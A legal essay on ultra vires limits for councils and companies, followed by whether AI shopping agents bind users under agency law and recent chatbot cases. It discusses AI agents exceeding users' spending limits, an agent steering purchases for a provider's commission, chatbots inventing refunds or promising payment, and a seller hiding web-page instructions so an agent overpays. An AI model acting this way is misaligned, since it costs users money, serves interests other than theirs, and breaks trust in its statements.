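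A law professor writing for Widener Law thought that the decision stretched section 124 too far. The section was meant for companies that acted beyond their purposes, and almost every modern company's purposes allow mergers. If it also protects completed acts that break other charter rules, a merger could stand even if the required supermajority of stockholders never approved it. The professor added that stockholders may now find it easier to get an injunction before a deal closes, since they can argue that no court will undo it later. Stockholders can still enforce directors' duties after a deal closes, but damages do not adequately replace the right to vote on it.

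### The council that bet on interest rates

Parliament did not give English councils the same freedom. The consequences became clear in January 1991, a few days before the 1989 Act's reforms took effect for companies.

Hammersmith and Fulham, a London borough, had about £390 million of debt in March 1989. It had also entered into many interest rate swaps, most of them in the previous two years. In a simple swap, two parties choose a notional sum that neither lends to the other. One pays interest on it at a fixed rate and the other at a rate that moves with the market, so whoever guessed correctly about interest rates makes a profit. A borrower with a variable-rate loan can hedge by using a swap to fix its interest costs, but a party with no matching loan is betting on rates.

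Ariyo (2024), in *The 'Hedging or Speculation' Question in Determining the Capacity of Public Bodies*, puts the council's total at 592 transactions on a notional £6 billion, against council spending of £85.7 million. The notional sum overstates what the council could lose, because nobody had to repay it and some swaps offset others. Even so, if none of the swaps had offset each other, a one-percentage-point change in interest rates would have cost or earned the council £60 million a year.

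The district auditor, Anthony Hazell, asked the courts to declare the swaps unlawful. By the time the case reached the House of Lords, the council supported him, arguing that its own contracts were void. The banks conceded that the swaps made between April 1987 and July 1988 were unlawful, but argued that some later ones might be valid. The Court of Appeal had agreed with them.

In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991), the Lords held that the council had no power to make any of its interest rate swaps. Lord Templeman said that a council, although elected, "is not a sovereign body" and can do only what Parliament expressly or impliedly authorises. The banks relied on a statute that let councils do anything incidental to their functions, which included borrowing. This test was much like the one Lord Selborne had applied to railways in 1880. But the council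 had not needed the swaps to borrow, or to choose between a fixed and a variable rate. It had hoped to profit from forecasting interest rates correctly and use the profits to pay the interest on its loans, and the Lords did not regard that as incidental to borrowing.

The decision applied to careful swaps as well as reckless ones, because councils had no power to use swaps even to fix their interest costs. It did not affect ordinary loans. On the day of the judgment a minister, Baroness Blatch, told Parliament that the law already protected lenders, who did not have to ask whether a council had power to borrow (Hansard, *HL Deb 24 January 1991 vol 525 c16WA*, 1991). Parliament had therefore already dropped the strict rule for councils' most common financial contract. Swaps had appeared only around 1981, and no statute protected the banks that sold them.

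### Getting the money back

Banks and councils sued each other over the void swaps. *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham LBC*, an online encyclopedia article, quotes an early count of 42 banks suing 62 councils. In other cases a council sued because it had paid out more than it had received.

One of the two test cases concerned a swap between a German bank, Westdeutsche Landesbank, and the London borough of Islington. In June 1987 the bank paid Islington £2.5 million upfront, and in return Islington accepted worse interest terms over the life of the swap, an arrangement that amounted to a loan. Central government was then limiting what some councils could raise and borrow, and Lord Goff noted in *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v Islington London Borough Council* (1996) that upfront payments attracted councils because they fell outside the controls.

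Islington made four payments totalling £1,354,474.07 and then stopped. The trial judge ordered it to repay the balance of £1,145,525.93. Like Central in the sleeping-car case, the bank could claim only restitution, the return of what it had handed over, and not the profit it would have made if the swap had run for its full term.

By 1996 the parties disputed only the interest. The lower courts had awarded compound interest, which a bank would normally charge its own customers. The House of Lords, by three votes to two, allowed only simple interest, so Westdeutsche did not recover the full cost of being without its money for nine years. Lord Goff, who dissented, thought the case should have been easy, because each side only had to return what it had received. He also recorded the "grave concern" of foreign banks that had dealt with councils in good faith, without suspecting that such a technical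 rule might undo an ordinary commercial transaction.

Other claims took even longer. In *Kleinwort Benson Ltd. v. Lincoln City Council et al* (1998), seven years after *Hazell*, the House of Lords heard one bank's claims against four councils. Kleinwort Benson said it had paid them because it was mistaken about the law. English courts had traditionally refused to return money paid for that reason, but the Lords abandoned that rule to let the claims proceed.

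Restitution makes a void contract less harsh than it was for the coke supplier, at least when both sides have exchanged only money. But restitution took years of litigation to establish, and it depends on the public body being able to pay.

### Paying for advice, and promising to have the power

In *Haugesund v Depfa*, the bank Depfa tried to protect itself by taking legal advice before it advanced money to two Norwegian municipalities through swaps. Its solicitors wrongly advised that the municipalities had the capacity to enter into them. The municipalities invested the money and lost much of it. In 2010, the Court of Appeal held that the swaps were void but that the bank was entitled to have its money back. *Swaps in Another Dimension*, a law journal note, compares the judgment with the English swaps cases.

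The municipalities could not pay, so Depfa claimed against the solicitors, but it lost in 2011. Reed Smith's *Haugesund Kommune and another v. Depfa ACS Bank* (2011) explains that Depfa would not have made the swaps if it had received correct advice, but the solicitors had advised only on legal capacity. The bank lost its money because the municipalities' investments had failed, and that risk was outside the scope of the solicitors' duty.

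Depfa made the checks expected of a prudent outsider under the doctrine of constructive notice, and it still bore the loss. This is a serious problem for the view that outsiders can protect themselves by checking.

Credit Suisse had more success by relying on a promise. It had made swaps and similar contracts with Vestia, a Dutch housing association, and claimed €83,196,829 when it ended them in 2012. Vestia replied that it had capacity only to hedge its borrowing and that some of the contracts were speculative. In *Credit Suisse International v Stichting Vestia Groep* (2014), the High Court agreed that some were speculative. Simmons & Simmons' *High Court rejects ultra vires defence in ISDA swaps case* adds that the bank had to prove that Vestia had capacity. The employees who signed the speculative contracts also had no authority to do so.

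Vestia still lost, because it had promised in its master agreement, a standard contract that sets the terms for all later trades between the parties, that it had the power to make those trades. The promise was valid even though some of the trades were not, and it prevented Vestia from relying on its own incapacity. An earlier judge had reasoned that if a body lacks the power to contract, such a promise is void too, but Vestia had the power to hedge and therefore the power to sign a master agreement for hedging.

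The technique would not work for a council with no power to enter into any swap, because the council could not make a valid master agreement for swaps and its promise would fail too. The judge was aware of the objection that public bodies should not be able to enlarge their powers by promising that they have them. If every bank adds the promise to its standard terms, and a public body can lawfully make at least some of the trades, the limit on its powers will rarely protect the people for whom the legislature imposed it.

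### The doubt that remains

The Localism Act 2011 gave English councils a general power of competence, which lets them do almost anything an individual can do, but it did not end the argument over swaps. Nearly a decade later, Plymouth City Council used a swap to fix the cost of variable-rate debt. Blake, whose firm had advised on the transaction, wrote in *Interest rate swap deal demonstrates 'innovation'* (2020) that it bore little resemblance to the deals of the 1980s. The chief executive of CIPFA, the professional body for public finance accountants, said that Plymouth had exceeded its powers.

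After the Plymouth deal, Waller and Dorling wrote in *Interest rate swaps* that there were sound arguments that it was lawful, provided that a council uses a swap to reduce its risk. But the position was "not entirely clear", and banks' lawyers still wanted an express power to enter into swaps. They often ask the same of companies, a drafting habit left over from the old rule, although section 31 makes a company's objects unrestricted.

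Recent judgments have favoured the banks. 11KBW's *derivative contracts* cites a 2021 decision on the Italian town of Busto Arsizio for the view that a council can lawfully use a swap to hedge, and that an uncertain outcome does not by itself make a transaction speculative. In 2023 the Court of Appeal upheld swaps that Venice had made, reversing a judge who had found them speculative. Public bodies still describe the matter with some caution. According to Causeway Coast and Glens Borough Council's *Treasury Management Strategy 2026 27* (2026), the general power of competence in Northern Ireland "removes much of the uncertainty" about standalone swaps and similar contracts. The council will use them only where they clearly reduce its overall financial risk and after taking outside advice.

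Some of the remaining doubt arises because the limit depends on purpose. The same swap can be a hedge for a council with a matching loan and a bet for one without. The bank may not know the council's finances well enough to tell, and judges can disagree even after a full trial, as they did over Venice. Ariyo describes an even sharper conflict over oil derivatives, in which three banks each pursued Ceylon Petroleum, a Sri Lankan state company, after oil prices fell in 2008. Deutsche Bank and Standard Chartered persuaded their tribunals that the company had capacity, but Citibank did not. Braithwaite's *Thirty years of ultra vires* (2018) finds a contradiction in this part of English law between the courts' wish for a working derivatives market and a doctrine that remains harsh.

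### Who pays when a public body is bound

One argument for keeping the rule for public bodies is that it protects taxpayers, who have less control over their losses than shareholders do. A shareholder chooses to invest, can sell if the directors change the business, and usually cannot lose more than the price of the shares. A Hammersmith resident who disliked the council's interest rate swaps could move house or wait for the next election, but would meanwhile have owed tax to cover the losses. Future residents would have paid too because, as Lord Templeman explained, councils spread the cost of long-term projects over generations. A claim against the officials would not have helped much, since no council treasurer could repay losses on £6 billion of swaps.

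The limits also come from different sources. A company's founders write its objects and its shareholders can change them, whereas Parliament sets a council's powers, partly to control what councils do with public money. If the swap had bound Islington, the council could have avoided a borrowing control by finding a bank willing to call the loan something else. A duty on officials would not have prevented that if the council and the bank were both content with the deal.

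However, the rule did not deter the councils in the 1980s. Lord Goff recorded that everyone had assumed the swaps were within their powers. The rule also protects taxpayers unevenly, since a council that lost money on a void swap can claim it back, but one that made money may have to return it. Banks that fear another *Hazell* will charge councils more or refuse to deal with them. Taxpayers bear those costs every year, even when nobody exceeds a limit.

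Ariyo (2026), in *Capacity in derivatives with public bodies after Dexia credit local S.A*, argues that courts should consider who bears the loss as well as the body's legal form. The case concerned Trentino, an Italian company wholly owned by a provincial government. Trentino had used a swap connected to the funding of a science museum, and later argued that the swap was speculative and beyond its capacity. The High Court rejected the argument in 2024, partly because Trentino was a company and not a local authority. Ariyo accepts the result, since Trentino's governing rules allowed it to make "innovative" financial transactions, but objects that the province and its taxpayers would in practice pay for a judgment against Trentino.

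The objection is fair, but a body that can plead incapacity has a reason to describe the same contract in whichever way suits it at the time, and a wider rule would encourage this. Trentino had designed the swap itself, put it out to tender and chosen Dexia because its price was the best. It had also successfully argued in an Italian tax court that the swap was a hedge.

Parliament kept part of the rule for charities. Like taxpayers, donors have no shares to sell. They also gave their money for a particular purpose. Section 42 of the 2006 Act therefore withholds the usual protection of sections 39 and 40 from people who deal with a charitable company, unless they did not know it was a charity, or they gave full value without knowing that the act was outside the charity's constitution or its directors' powers. Whoever alleges knowledge must prove it. If a charity that runs a hospice buys a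 vineyard at the market price, an unsuspecting seller can keep the money. But if the charity sells its own building for less than it is worth to someone who knows it is a charity, the buyer is not protected, even if the buyer never read the constitution.

The charity rule depends on whether the price was fair and what the outsider actually knew, and an outsider can usually answer both questions. If it had applied to councils, it would probably have protected most of the banks that sold swaps in good faith and left the residents of Hammersmith to pay for the council's speculation.

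## Can an AI agent bind its user to a deal it was not allowed to make?

Whether a contract binds a company used to depend on whether the company had the power to make it, but now depends on whether the person who made it had authority. An adult has the capacity to buy almost anything, so for a consumer with an AI agent, the issue is the agent's authority. If the agent spends more than the user allowed, the seller's claim to the price depends on the law of agency, or on whatever rules replace it when the agent is software.

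### What the principal must have done

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an assistant who has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although the Postal Service would have charged $75. The assistant probably had actual authority to do this, because the employer gave no instruction about price. If the employer had set a limit of $100, FedEx could hold the employer to the deal only through apparent authority.

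The leading English case on apparent authority is *Freeman and Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). Two men, Kapoor and Hoon, formed a company to buy and resell an estate. The company's articles let the board appoint a managing director. It never appointed one, but Kapoor acted as managing director with the other directors' knowledge. He hired a firm of architects, who did the work and sent a bill. The company replied that Kapoor had no authority to hire them.

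The Court of Appeal made the company pay. Lord Justice Diplock set out four conditions for holding a company to a contract that its agent had no actual authority to make. Someone must have represented to the outsider that the agent had authority to make this kind of contract. Whoever did so must have had actual authority to manage the company's business, or the part of it that the contract concerned. The outsider must have relied on the representation. The company's constitution must not have deprived it of the capacity to make the contract or the power to delegate that task. The board had represented that Kapoor was in charge by letting him act as if he were, and the architects had relied on that.

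Diplock's last condition restated the ultra vires rule. The Companies Act 2006 has since removed most of that rule's force for companies, but it still matters for public bodies. If a council has no power to trade in toner, a history of paid invoices cannot give its AI agent apparent authority to do so.

Apparent authority arises between the principal and the outsider, and Diplock called the agent a "stranger" to it. The House of Lords applied this point strictly in *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986). Mundogas was selling a ship, and the buyers wanted it to hire the ship back for three years. Magelssen, a vice-president of Mundogas, signed a three-year charter without authority while corruptly colluding with the broker. His superiors knew only of a one-year charter. The buyers knew that someone in Magelssen's position could not normally agree to three years on his own, but he told them that head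 office had approved it. When Mundogas gave the ship back after a year, the buyers sued and lost. By giving Magelssen his job, Mundogas had represented that he had the usual powers of that job, which did not include agreeing to this charter. Only Magelssen had told the buyers of any special approval, and if his word had been enough, any agent could enlarge their own authority by lying about it.

In *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* (1993), a bank's senior manager told a customer that the bank had approved some financing. The customer knew that the manager could not approve it himself, but the Court of Appeal still held the bank to the offer because a manager in his position had apparent authority to pass on head office's decisions.

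American law has much the same rule. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires the outsider's belief in the agent's authority to be "traceable to the principal's manifestations". These can be words or conduct, such as paying earlier bills without complaint. A belief is not reasonable if the outsider knows of the limit, or if the deal is odd enough that a sensible person would have checked.

Under these rules, an AI agent's statements about its own authority would carry little weight. If an agent tells a shop that its user has approved the price, *Armagas* suggests that the shop cannot rely on the message alone. A face check in the user's wallet is much better evidence, because the user performs it. A provider's assurance is harder to classify. It does not come from the user, but a user who signs up to a service that vouches for its customers' orders has arguably authorised the provider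 to do so.

Sellers know roughly what someone with the title of purchasing manager may buy. They have no comparable custom to rely on for a consumer's AI agent, and two people who use the same product can set very different limits. Past dealings, such as the toner supplier's with the council, are a firmer basis for inferring authority, but a shop that receives its first order from an account has none.

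Much also depends on whether the seller can see the limit. If the council's order had come with a readable ceiling of $500, the supplier could not reasonably have believed that the agent was authorized to spend $640. A ceiling that appears only in the user's app does not affect the supplier's belief. The user therefore has a reason to disclose the limit to sellers, but may also want to hide it while the agent is negotiating the price.

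### Adopting the deal afterwards

A user who decides to keep what the agent bought can ratify the purchase, which then has the same effect as if the agent had had authority all along. The user can ratify expressly or through conduct that others may reasonably take as consent. If the council's office manager sees the $640 invoice and installs the cartridges anyway, the council has probably ratified the order, provided the manager had authority to approve it.

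The Restatement also requires the principal to know the material facts and to ratify the whole transaction. A user who accepts a delivery without learning that it came with a subscription has therefore not necessarily ratified the subscription. The council also cannot keep the premium toner and refuse to pay for the overnight delivery.

Silence can amount to ratification too, if a reasonable person would have objected. This could bind users whose agents report every purchase. Someone who reads that the agent has spent $640 and does nothing for a month is in a weak position to complain. It would be harsher to infer consent from one entry among several hundred in a log the user may never have opened.

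English and American law differ on whether the other side can back out before the deal is ratified. In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), Lambert offered to buy a company's sugar works, and a director accepted without authority. Lambert then withdrew the offer, but the company later ratified the acceptance and held him to it. Under the Restatement, it is too late to ratify once the outsider has withdrawn, so an American seller who learns that an AI agent exceeded its limit may be able to cancel before the user decides whether to ratify.

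Another English case, *Keighley Maxsted v Durant* (1901), arose from a spending limit. Roberts, a corn merchant, had authority to buy wheat for himself and a firm up to a set price. He bought at a higher price, in his own name, without mentioning the firm. The firm agreed the next day to take a share but then backed out, and the seller sued it. The House of Lords held that the firm could not have ratified the contract, because Roberts had not claimed to be acting for anyone else. The Restatement would allow ratification in such a case. An AI agent usually orders in the user's name, so the English rule would matter mainly where a provider buys through its own account and passes the goods on.

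### A promise from someone with no money

If the principal is not liable and does not ratify the contract, the outsider can usually sue the human agent, because an agent who makes a contract for someone else impliedly promises to have authority to do so. In *Collen v Wright* (1857), a land agent granted a lease of a farm for twelve and a half years, longer than the owner had authorised. The tenant could not enforce the lease against the owner, but recovered his loss from the agent's estate, even though the agent had honestly believed he had authority.

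If apparent authority fails, the outsider cannot hold the principal to the contract but can sue the agent for breaking the promise that they had authority. This claim covers the benefit that the contract would have brought. The outsider has no such claim if they knew that the agent lacked authority, or if the agent had made clear that they were not promising to have it.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out that an AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court, so its implied promise would be worthless even if a court were willing to find one. Unless someone else had given a similar promise, the seller would be left trying to recover the goods or their value, much like a company's supplier under the old ultra vires rule.

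Giving the software money of its own would create a different problem. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites Matthew Oliver's argument that an AI program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Agency law exists largely to control such conflicts. Kolt adds that a threat of damages would do little to prevent failures that come from incompetence. An AI agent may fail because it can't handle an unfamiliar task, rather than because it is tempted to cheat, as a human agent may be.

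A seller could ask the provider to promise that its agents will stay within their users' limits. The general law of agency does not clearly impose that promise, and providers have little reason to volunteer it. Desai and Riedl expect companies to offer AI agents on terms like those for other software, which disclaim any promise that the product will work perfectly. A user who has to pay for an unwanted purchase may therefore struggle to recover the money from the provider.

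### A tool or an agent?

The analysis so far has treated the software as a human agent, which the Restatement does not allow. One of its comments, published in 2006, states that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt notes that this sentence begins with "at present", which leaves room for a different rule as technology advances, and that the comment relies on a single article and omits earlier writers who disagreed.

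Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement, holds to its position in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). As Mik explains in a review of the article, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), DeMott considers an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and not the legal agent of either. Agency requires two persons to consent to the relationship. The agent owes the principal loyalty, accepts the principal's control and can be liable to both the principal and outsiders. Software is not a person and cannot consent. Its ability to work without supervision doesn't change this, because only the law can decide who counts as a person.

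DeMott still finds a use for apparent authority. If someone presents a tool to outsiders as if it could act for them, the law could hold them to that appearance. A user would then be unable to answer a seller's claim by saying that nobody instructed the software to place the order. The seller cannot see the instructions or tell whether the program is working properly.

Mik agrees that AI agents are tools but doubts that the doctrine of apparent authority is needed to hold their users liable, since users are liable for their tools anyway. The doctrine also assumes that the outsider sees two parties, a principal and someone acting for the principal, but Mik would not think of Amazon and an Amazon shopping bot as separate. The doctrine is even harder to apply if the software works invisibly in the background, or if the other side also uses an AI agent and no person is there to believe that the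 first agent has authority.

The first objection seems right but incomplete. A user might reply that the tool malfunctioned or that someone else took control of it, and a court would then have to decide when the tool's output counts as the user's act. The court could look to the reasonable expectations of the person who received the order. Mik's second objection is strongest where a company runs a bot on its own website. It is weaker for a consumer's shopping agent, since a shop that accepts agent traffic may know that it is dealing with software and that a person has set limits on it.

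Scholars on the other side think the analogy with a human agent is close enough to apply directly. Kolt quotes John Fischer's view that a computer doing a human agent's job should receive the same legal treatment. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law already accounts for agents having discretion and sometimes disobeying instructions. An AI agent that ignores a budget is therefore a familiar problem for courts.

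Applying agency law in full would also bring in rules that its supporters may not want. Under one of them, a principal counts as knowing whatever the agent knows that is material to the agent's duties. If an AI agent read a page of terms, its user would therefore have notice of every clause. In Wagman's holiday example, the family would count as knowing that the counteroffer removed their checked bags. DeMott recognizes that this rule could simplify litigation. Mik warns that it was made for knowledge in human minds and that it is hard to establish what a neural network "knows".

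### Agency law as a list of problems

Kolt, like Desai and Riedl, draws on agency law without claiming that AI agents are agents in law. Kolt uses it to analyze AI agents because they, like human agents, have information that the principal lacks, need discretion and may serve someone else's interests. Someone who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website has not specified the website, products or customers. Under agency law, an agent should interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes ask what it means. Kolt therefore suggests training AI agents to remain uncertain about what their users want, so that they ask more often.

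Agency law also restricts delegation. A human agent can generally appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. An AI agent may pass part of a purchase to another AI agent without asking anyone. Kolt thinks the old rule could be adapted, but doubts it would settle all the questions about long chains of software.

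Kolt is more pessimistic about borrowing the law's methods of control. Dismissal, damages and disgrace work on people who value their jobs, money and reputations. Supervision works badly if an agent acts faster than anyone can follow. Kolt would therefore impose liability on the people and companies involved. It would depend on who could have prevented the harm, given their information about the agent and their power to change it, and on who has the resources to put it right.

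Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and ask whether software can avoid them in other ways. They have more confidence in the existing infrastructure of online commerce. An AI agent can buy something only by sending a properly formed request to the seller's system, which then sends a payment request to the bank. Each system can check the buyer's identity and reject the request. A human agent might misstate their authority, as Magelssen did, but a computer system can require proof of the buyer's identity and the extent of the agent's authority.

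One test case is a historian who asks an AI agent to acquire references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that two sellers' pricing programs have bid up to $24 million, and tries to buy it. The card company declines the payment because it exceeds the historian's credit limit, the seller's system rejects the order, and the agent reports that it failed.

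The example shows that absurd purchases are easy to stop, but ordinary overspending is harder to stop because it often falls within the card's ceiling, as the council's toner order did. Desai and Riedl also mention spending limits in the agent's own software, but these catch only mistakes that the user anticipated. The card company's refusal is even less useful if a business buys on invoice, since the supplier may ship before anyone asks a bank for money.

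Desai and Riedl also find a gap in how companies train AI models. Companies usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but an agent can be all three without being loyal. Suppose a user asks for a record player under $450 and the agent buys one for $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300. The purchase is within the limit, but if the agent chose the more expensive shop because its provider earns a commission there, a human agent who did the same would have broken the duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl want developers to add loyalty to the aims of training, along with disclosure of whether the agent is acting on the user's behalf. They note that OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 ranked the instructions of the company deploying a model above those of its user. They argue that such a model would legally be the company's agent rather than the user's.

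### A $900 record player

Suppose a user sets a $500 limit for a record player. The agent buys one for $900 from a shop where the user has never bought anything, using the user's name, address and saved card details. The shop ships it, but the user returns the parcel unopened, disputes the charge, and argues that the agent exceeded its instructions.

On DeMott's view, the plea should fail. The user chose the tool and used it to buy things, and the shop had no way of knowing about the limit. Contract law generally judges people by what their words and conduct reasonably convey to the other side, so a customer who types 10 when they mean 1 has usually ordered 10. The main exception is a mistake that the other side must have noticed. In *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939), sellers offered hare skins at a price per pound, although the trade had always priced them per piece, as had the parties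 in their own discussions. The buyers tried to enforce the bargain, and the court refused. This exception would not help the user, because $900 is not a strange price for a record player.

A court that treated the software as a true agent might decide for the user. The agent had no actual authority to spend $900, so the shop would have to show that something the user had done led it to believe otherwise. With no past dealings, it could point only to the name and the saved card, and judges would disagree about whether that was enough. If the shop lost, its claim against the agent for a false promise of authority would be worthless.

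Calling the software an agent helps the user avoid the contract. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, explains that a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, so agency law is least helpful when an AI system acts outside its user's control. An outsider also most needs someone to sue in these cases.

Neither Kolt nor Desai and Riedl offer a rule for whether the user owes the shop $900. Under Kolt's approach to liability, the provider would probably bear much of the final loss if the agent ignored a clear limit, since the provider can test and change the software. The contract could still stand, in which case the user would pay the shop and then claim from the provider. Desai and Riedl would want the limit to stop the order before it reached the shop. They also reject any argument that the software is a separate entity responsible for its own actions,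 because they fear companies would use it to escape liability. Both articles therefore fit better with treating the broken limit as a complaint against the provider than as a defence against the shop.

This seems the better way to divide the loss when the provider has to answer the user's complaint. The shop can judge whether an order looks normal, but it cannot investigate a private setting. The user can at least choose the product and set the limit. If the provider's terms exclude its liability, however, protecting the shop leaves the whole loss with a consumer who gave a clear instruction and could not check that the software would follow it.

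Legislators have begun to rule out the broadest form of the defence, that the AI acted on its own. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper on whether developers, deployers or users should be able to use this defence when an AI system causes harm. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a California statute now bars defendants from arguing that AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The statute is about harm, so a court might not apply it to a shop's ordinary claim for the price. Barring the defence also doesn't settle which of the people behind the agent should pay.

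### Statutes that avoid the question

American legislators addressed automated contracts long before AI agents could make purchases. In 1999, the Uniform Law Commission completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute for states to adopt. Every state except New York has enacted a version. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program, or other automated means, that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Under the official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, despite its name, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results.

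Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. A person and an electronic agent can also form one, for example when the person clicks a button knowing that it will complete the purchase. The section does not cover what happens if a program breaks its user's rules. Section 9 attributes a record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the comments, includes acts done through an electronic agent. A user who sent an AI agent shopping will therefore find it hard to argue that the order was somebody else's.

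The drafters foresaw that this might become too simple. In their comments, they assumed a program that works within its preset instructions, but noted that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs that learn from experience and write their own instructions, and that courts could then interpret the definition to take account of those abilities. They did not suggest how that should affect an order the user had forbidden.

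Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with another person's electronic agent if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must notify the other side promptly on discovering the error, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have used or benefited from it. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page can therefore undo the order if they meet these conditions. The other side cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions.

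The wording fits AI agents badly. If the user's AI agent mistakenly orders 100 items, the individual has not made the error. If the user mistypes the limit when instructing the AI agent, the individual has made an error, but in dealing with their own electronic agent and not the shop's. A sympathetic court might treat the AI agent's error as the user's, but it would then have to decide whether a confirmation page gives an opportunity to correct an error when only software sees the page. Where section 10 gives no right to undo the order, the user must rely on the ordinary law of mistake, under which regretting the price is usually not enough.

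The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts made through electronic agents in similar terms. A contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Attribution depends on other law, so the Act does not settle whether a particular contract binds the user.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, went further in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract can be valid even if no person reviewed an automated system's individual actions. Those actions are attributed according to any procedure the parties have agreed on or, if there is none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. No one has to decide whether the system is an agent or what authority it had.

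The model law also bars the other party from relying on an action if the person to whom the law attributes it could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it. The buyer of the $900 record player would not meet the second condition, because nothing about the order would have alerted the shop. The historian would have a good case against a seller who accepted $24 million for a book, and so would a user whose agent overpaid because the seller had hidden instructions for it in a web page.

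This comes close to the result in the hare-skins case, but it depends on what the user could have expected from the system as well as what the other side should have noticed. The first condition could become harder to satisfy as people learn how AI agents fail. A user who has read that agents sometimes ignore budgets may struggle to show that they could not reasonably have expected overspending. The rule could then protect careful, well-informed users less than it should, even against a seller who knew that something had gone wrong.

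European reformers have concentrated on consumers. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars that drafts model laws, has developed principles for digital assistants that make consumer contracts. The principles attribute the assistant's actions to the consumer, but also call for consumers to control its settings and for conflicts of interest to be disclosed. The Law Commission of England and Wales's July 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law raised problems of liability and the possibility of legal personality for AI systems, but made no proposals for reform. An English court deciding the record-player case would still have to start from *Freeman and Lockyer*, *Armagas* and the ordinary law of mistake.

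## How have courts decided disputes over promises and trades made by software?

In August 2026 a US appeals court considering an AI shopping agent found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for such agents, according to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Judges have decided several disputes about simpler software, usually because a company did not want to be bound by something its own system had sent to a customer. None of the decisions below concerned an AI agent that broke its user's spending limit, so they apply to the $900 record player only by analogy.

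### A refund that the airline did not offer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to a chatbot on Air Canada's website, people who had already travelled could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt spent just over 1,600 Canadian dollars on two flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but the airline refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

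Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and found the argument "remarkable". The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the website. The argument would have been weak even if a person had given the advice, because a company is generally responsible for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work.

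Rivers based the decision on negligent misrepresentation, which compensates people who reasonably rely on a careless and misleading statement, and did not ask whether the chatbot had apparent authority to offer a refund or whether its answer had become part of the contract. A company can defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that it took care. If an airline had tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot still invented a refund, the customer might lose. Under apparent authority, the airline's care would not matter if the airline had given the customer reason to believe that the chatbot could speak for it.

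The damages award blurs this distinction. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full price, and said damages should put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the bad advice. But he awarded the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare, which is the refund the chatbot had described.

In an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind the courts. Air Canada also defended the case poorly, filing neither the contract terms it relied on nor any information about the nature of its chatbot. The case suggests that blaming the chatbot is a bad defence, but it is weak authority on when a chatbot's offer binds a company.

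### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China considered whether a chatbot's promise was binding. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang used a general-purpose chatbot to research universities for his sibling, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it insisted that it was right. According to Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, it then promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou court. Liang sued the company that ran the chatbot for 9,999 yuan and lost in December 2025.

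The promise could bind the company only if it was the company's declaration of intent, which in Chinese civil law is an expression of will meant to have legal effect. The court decided that it was not, for four reasons that Song and Wu (2026) list in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a report for the People's Court Daily. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be the company's messenger, agent or representative. The company had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate its own intentions. Ordinary expectations and trade practice did not yet give Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise. And nothing showed that the company had ever indicated it was willing to be bound by the model's output.

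Liang also claimed that the false information had harmed him. The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so he had to prove that the company was at fault. The company had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat itself, and had used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents before it answers. The court decided that these measures amounted to reasonable care and that Liang had not proved any loss.

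Neither side appealed. The court had not published the full judgment by February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a summary by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. The decision carries limited weight because it came from a court of first instance.

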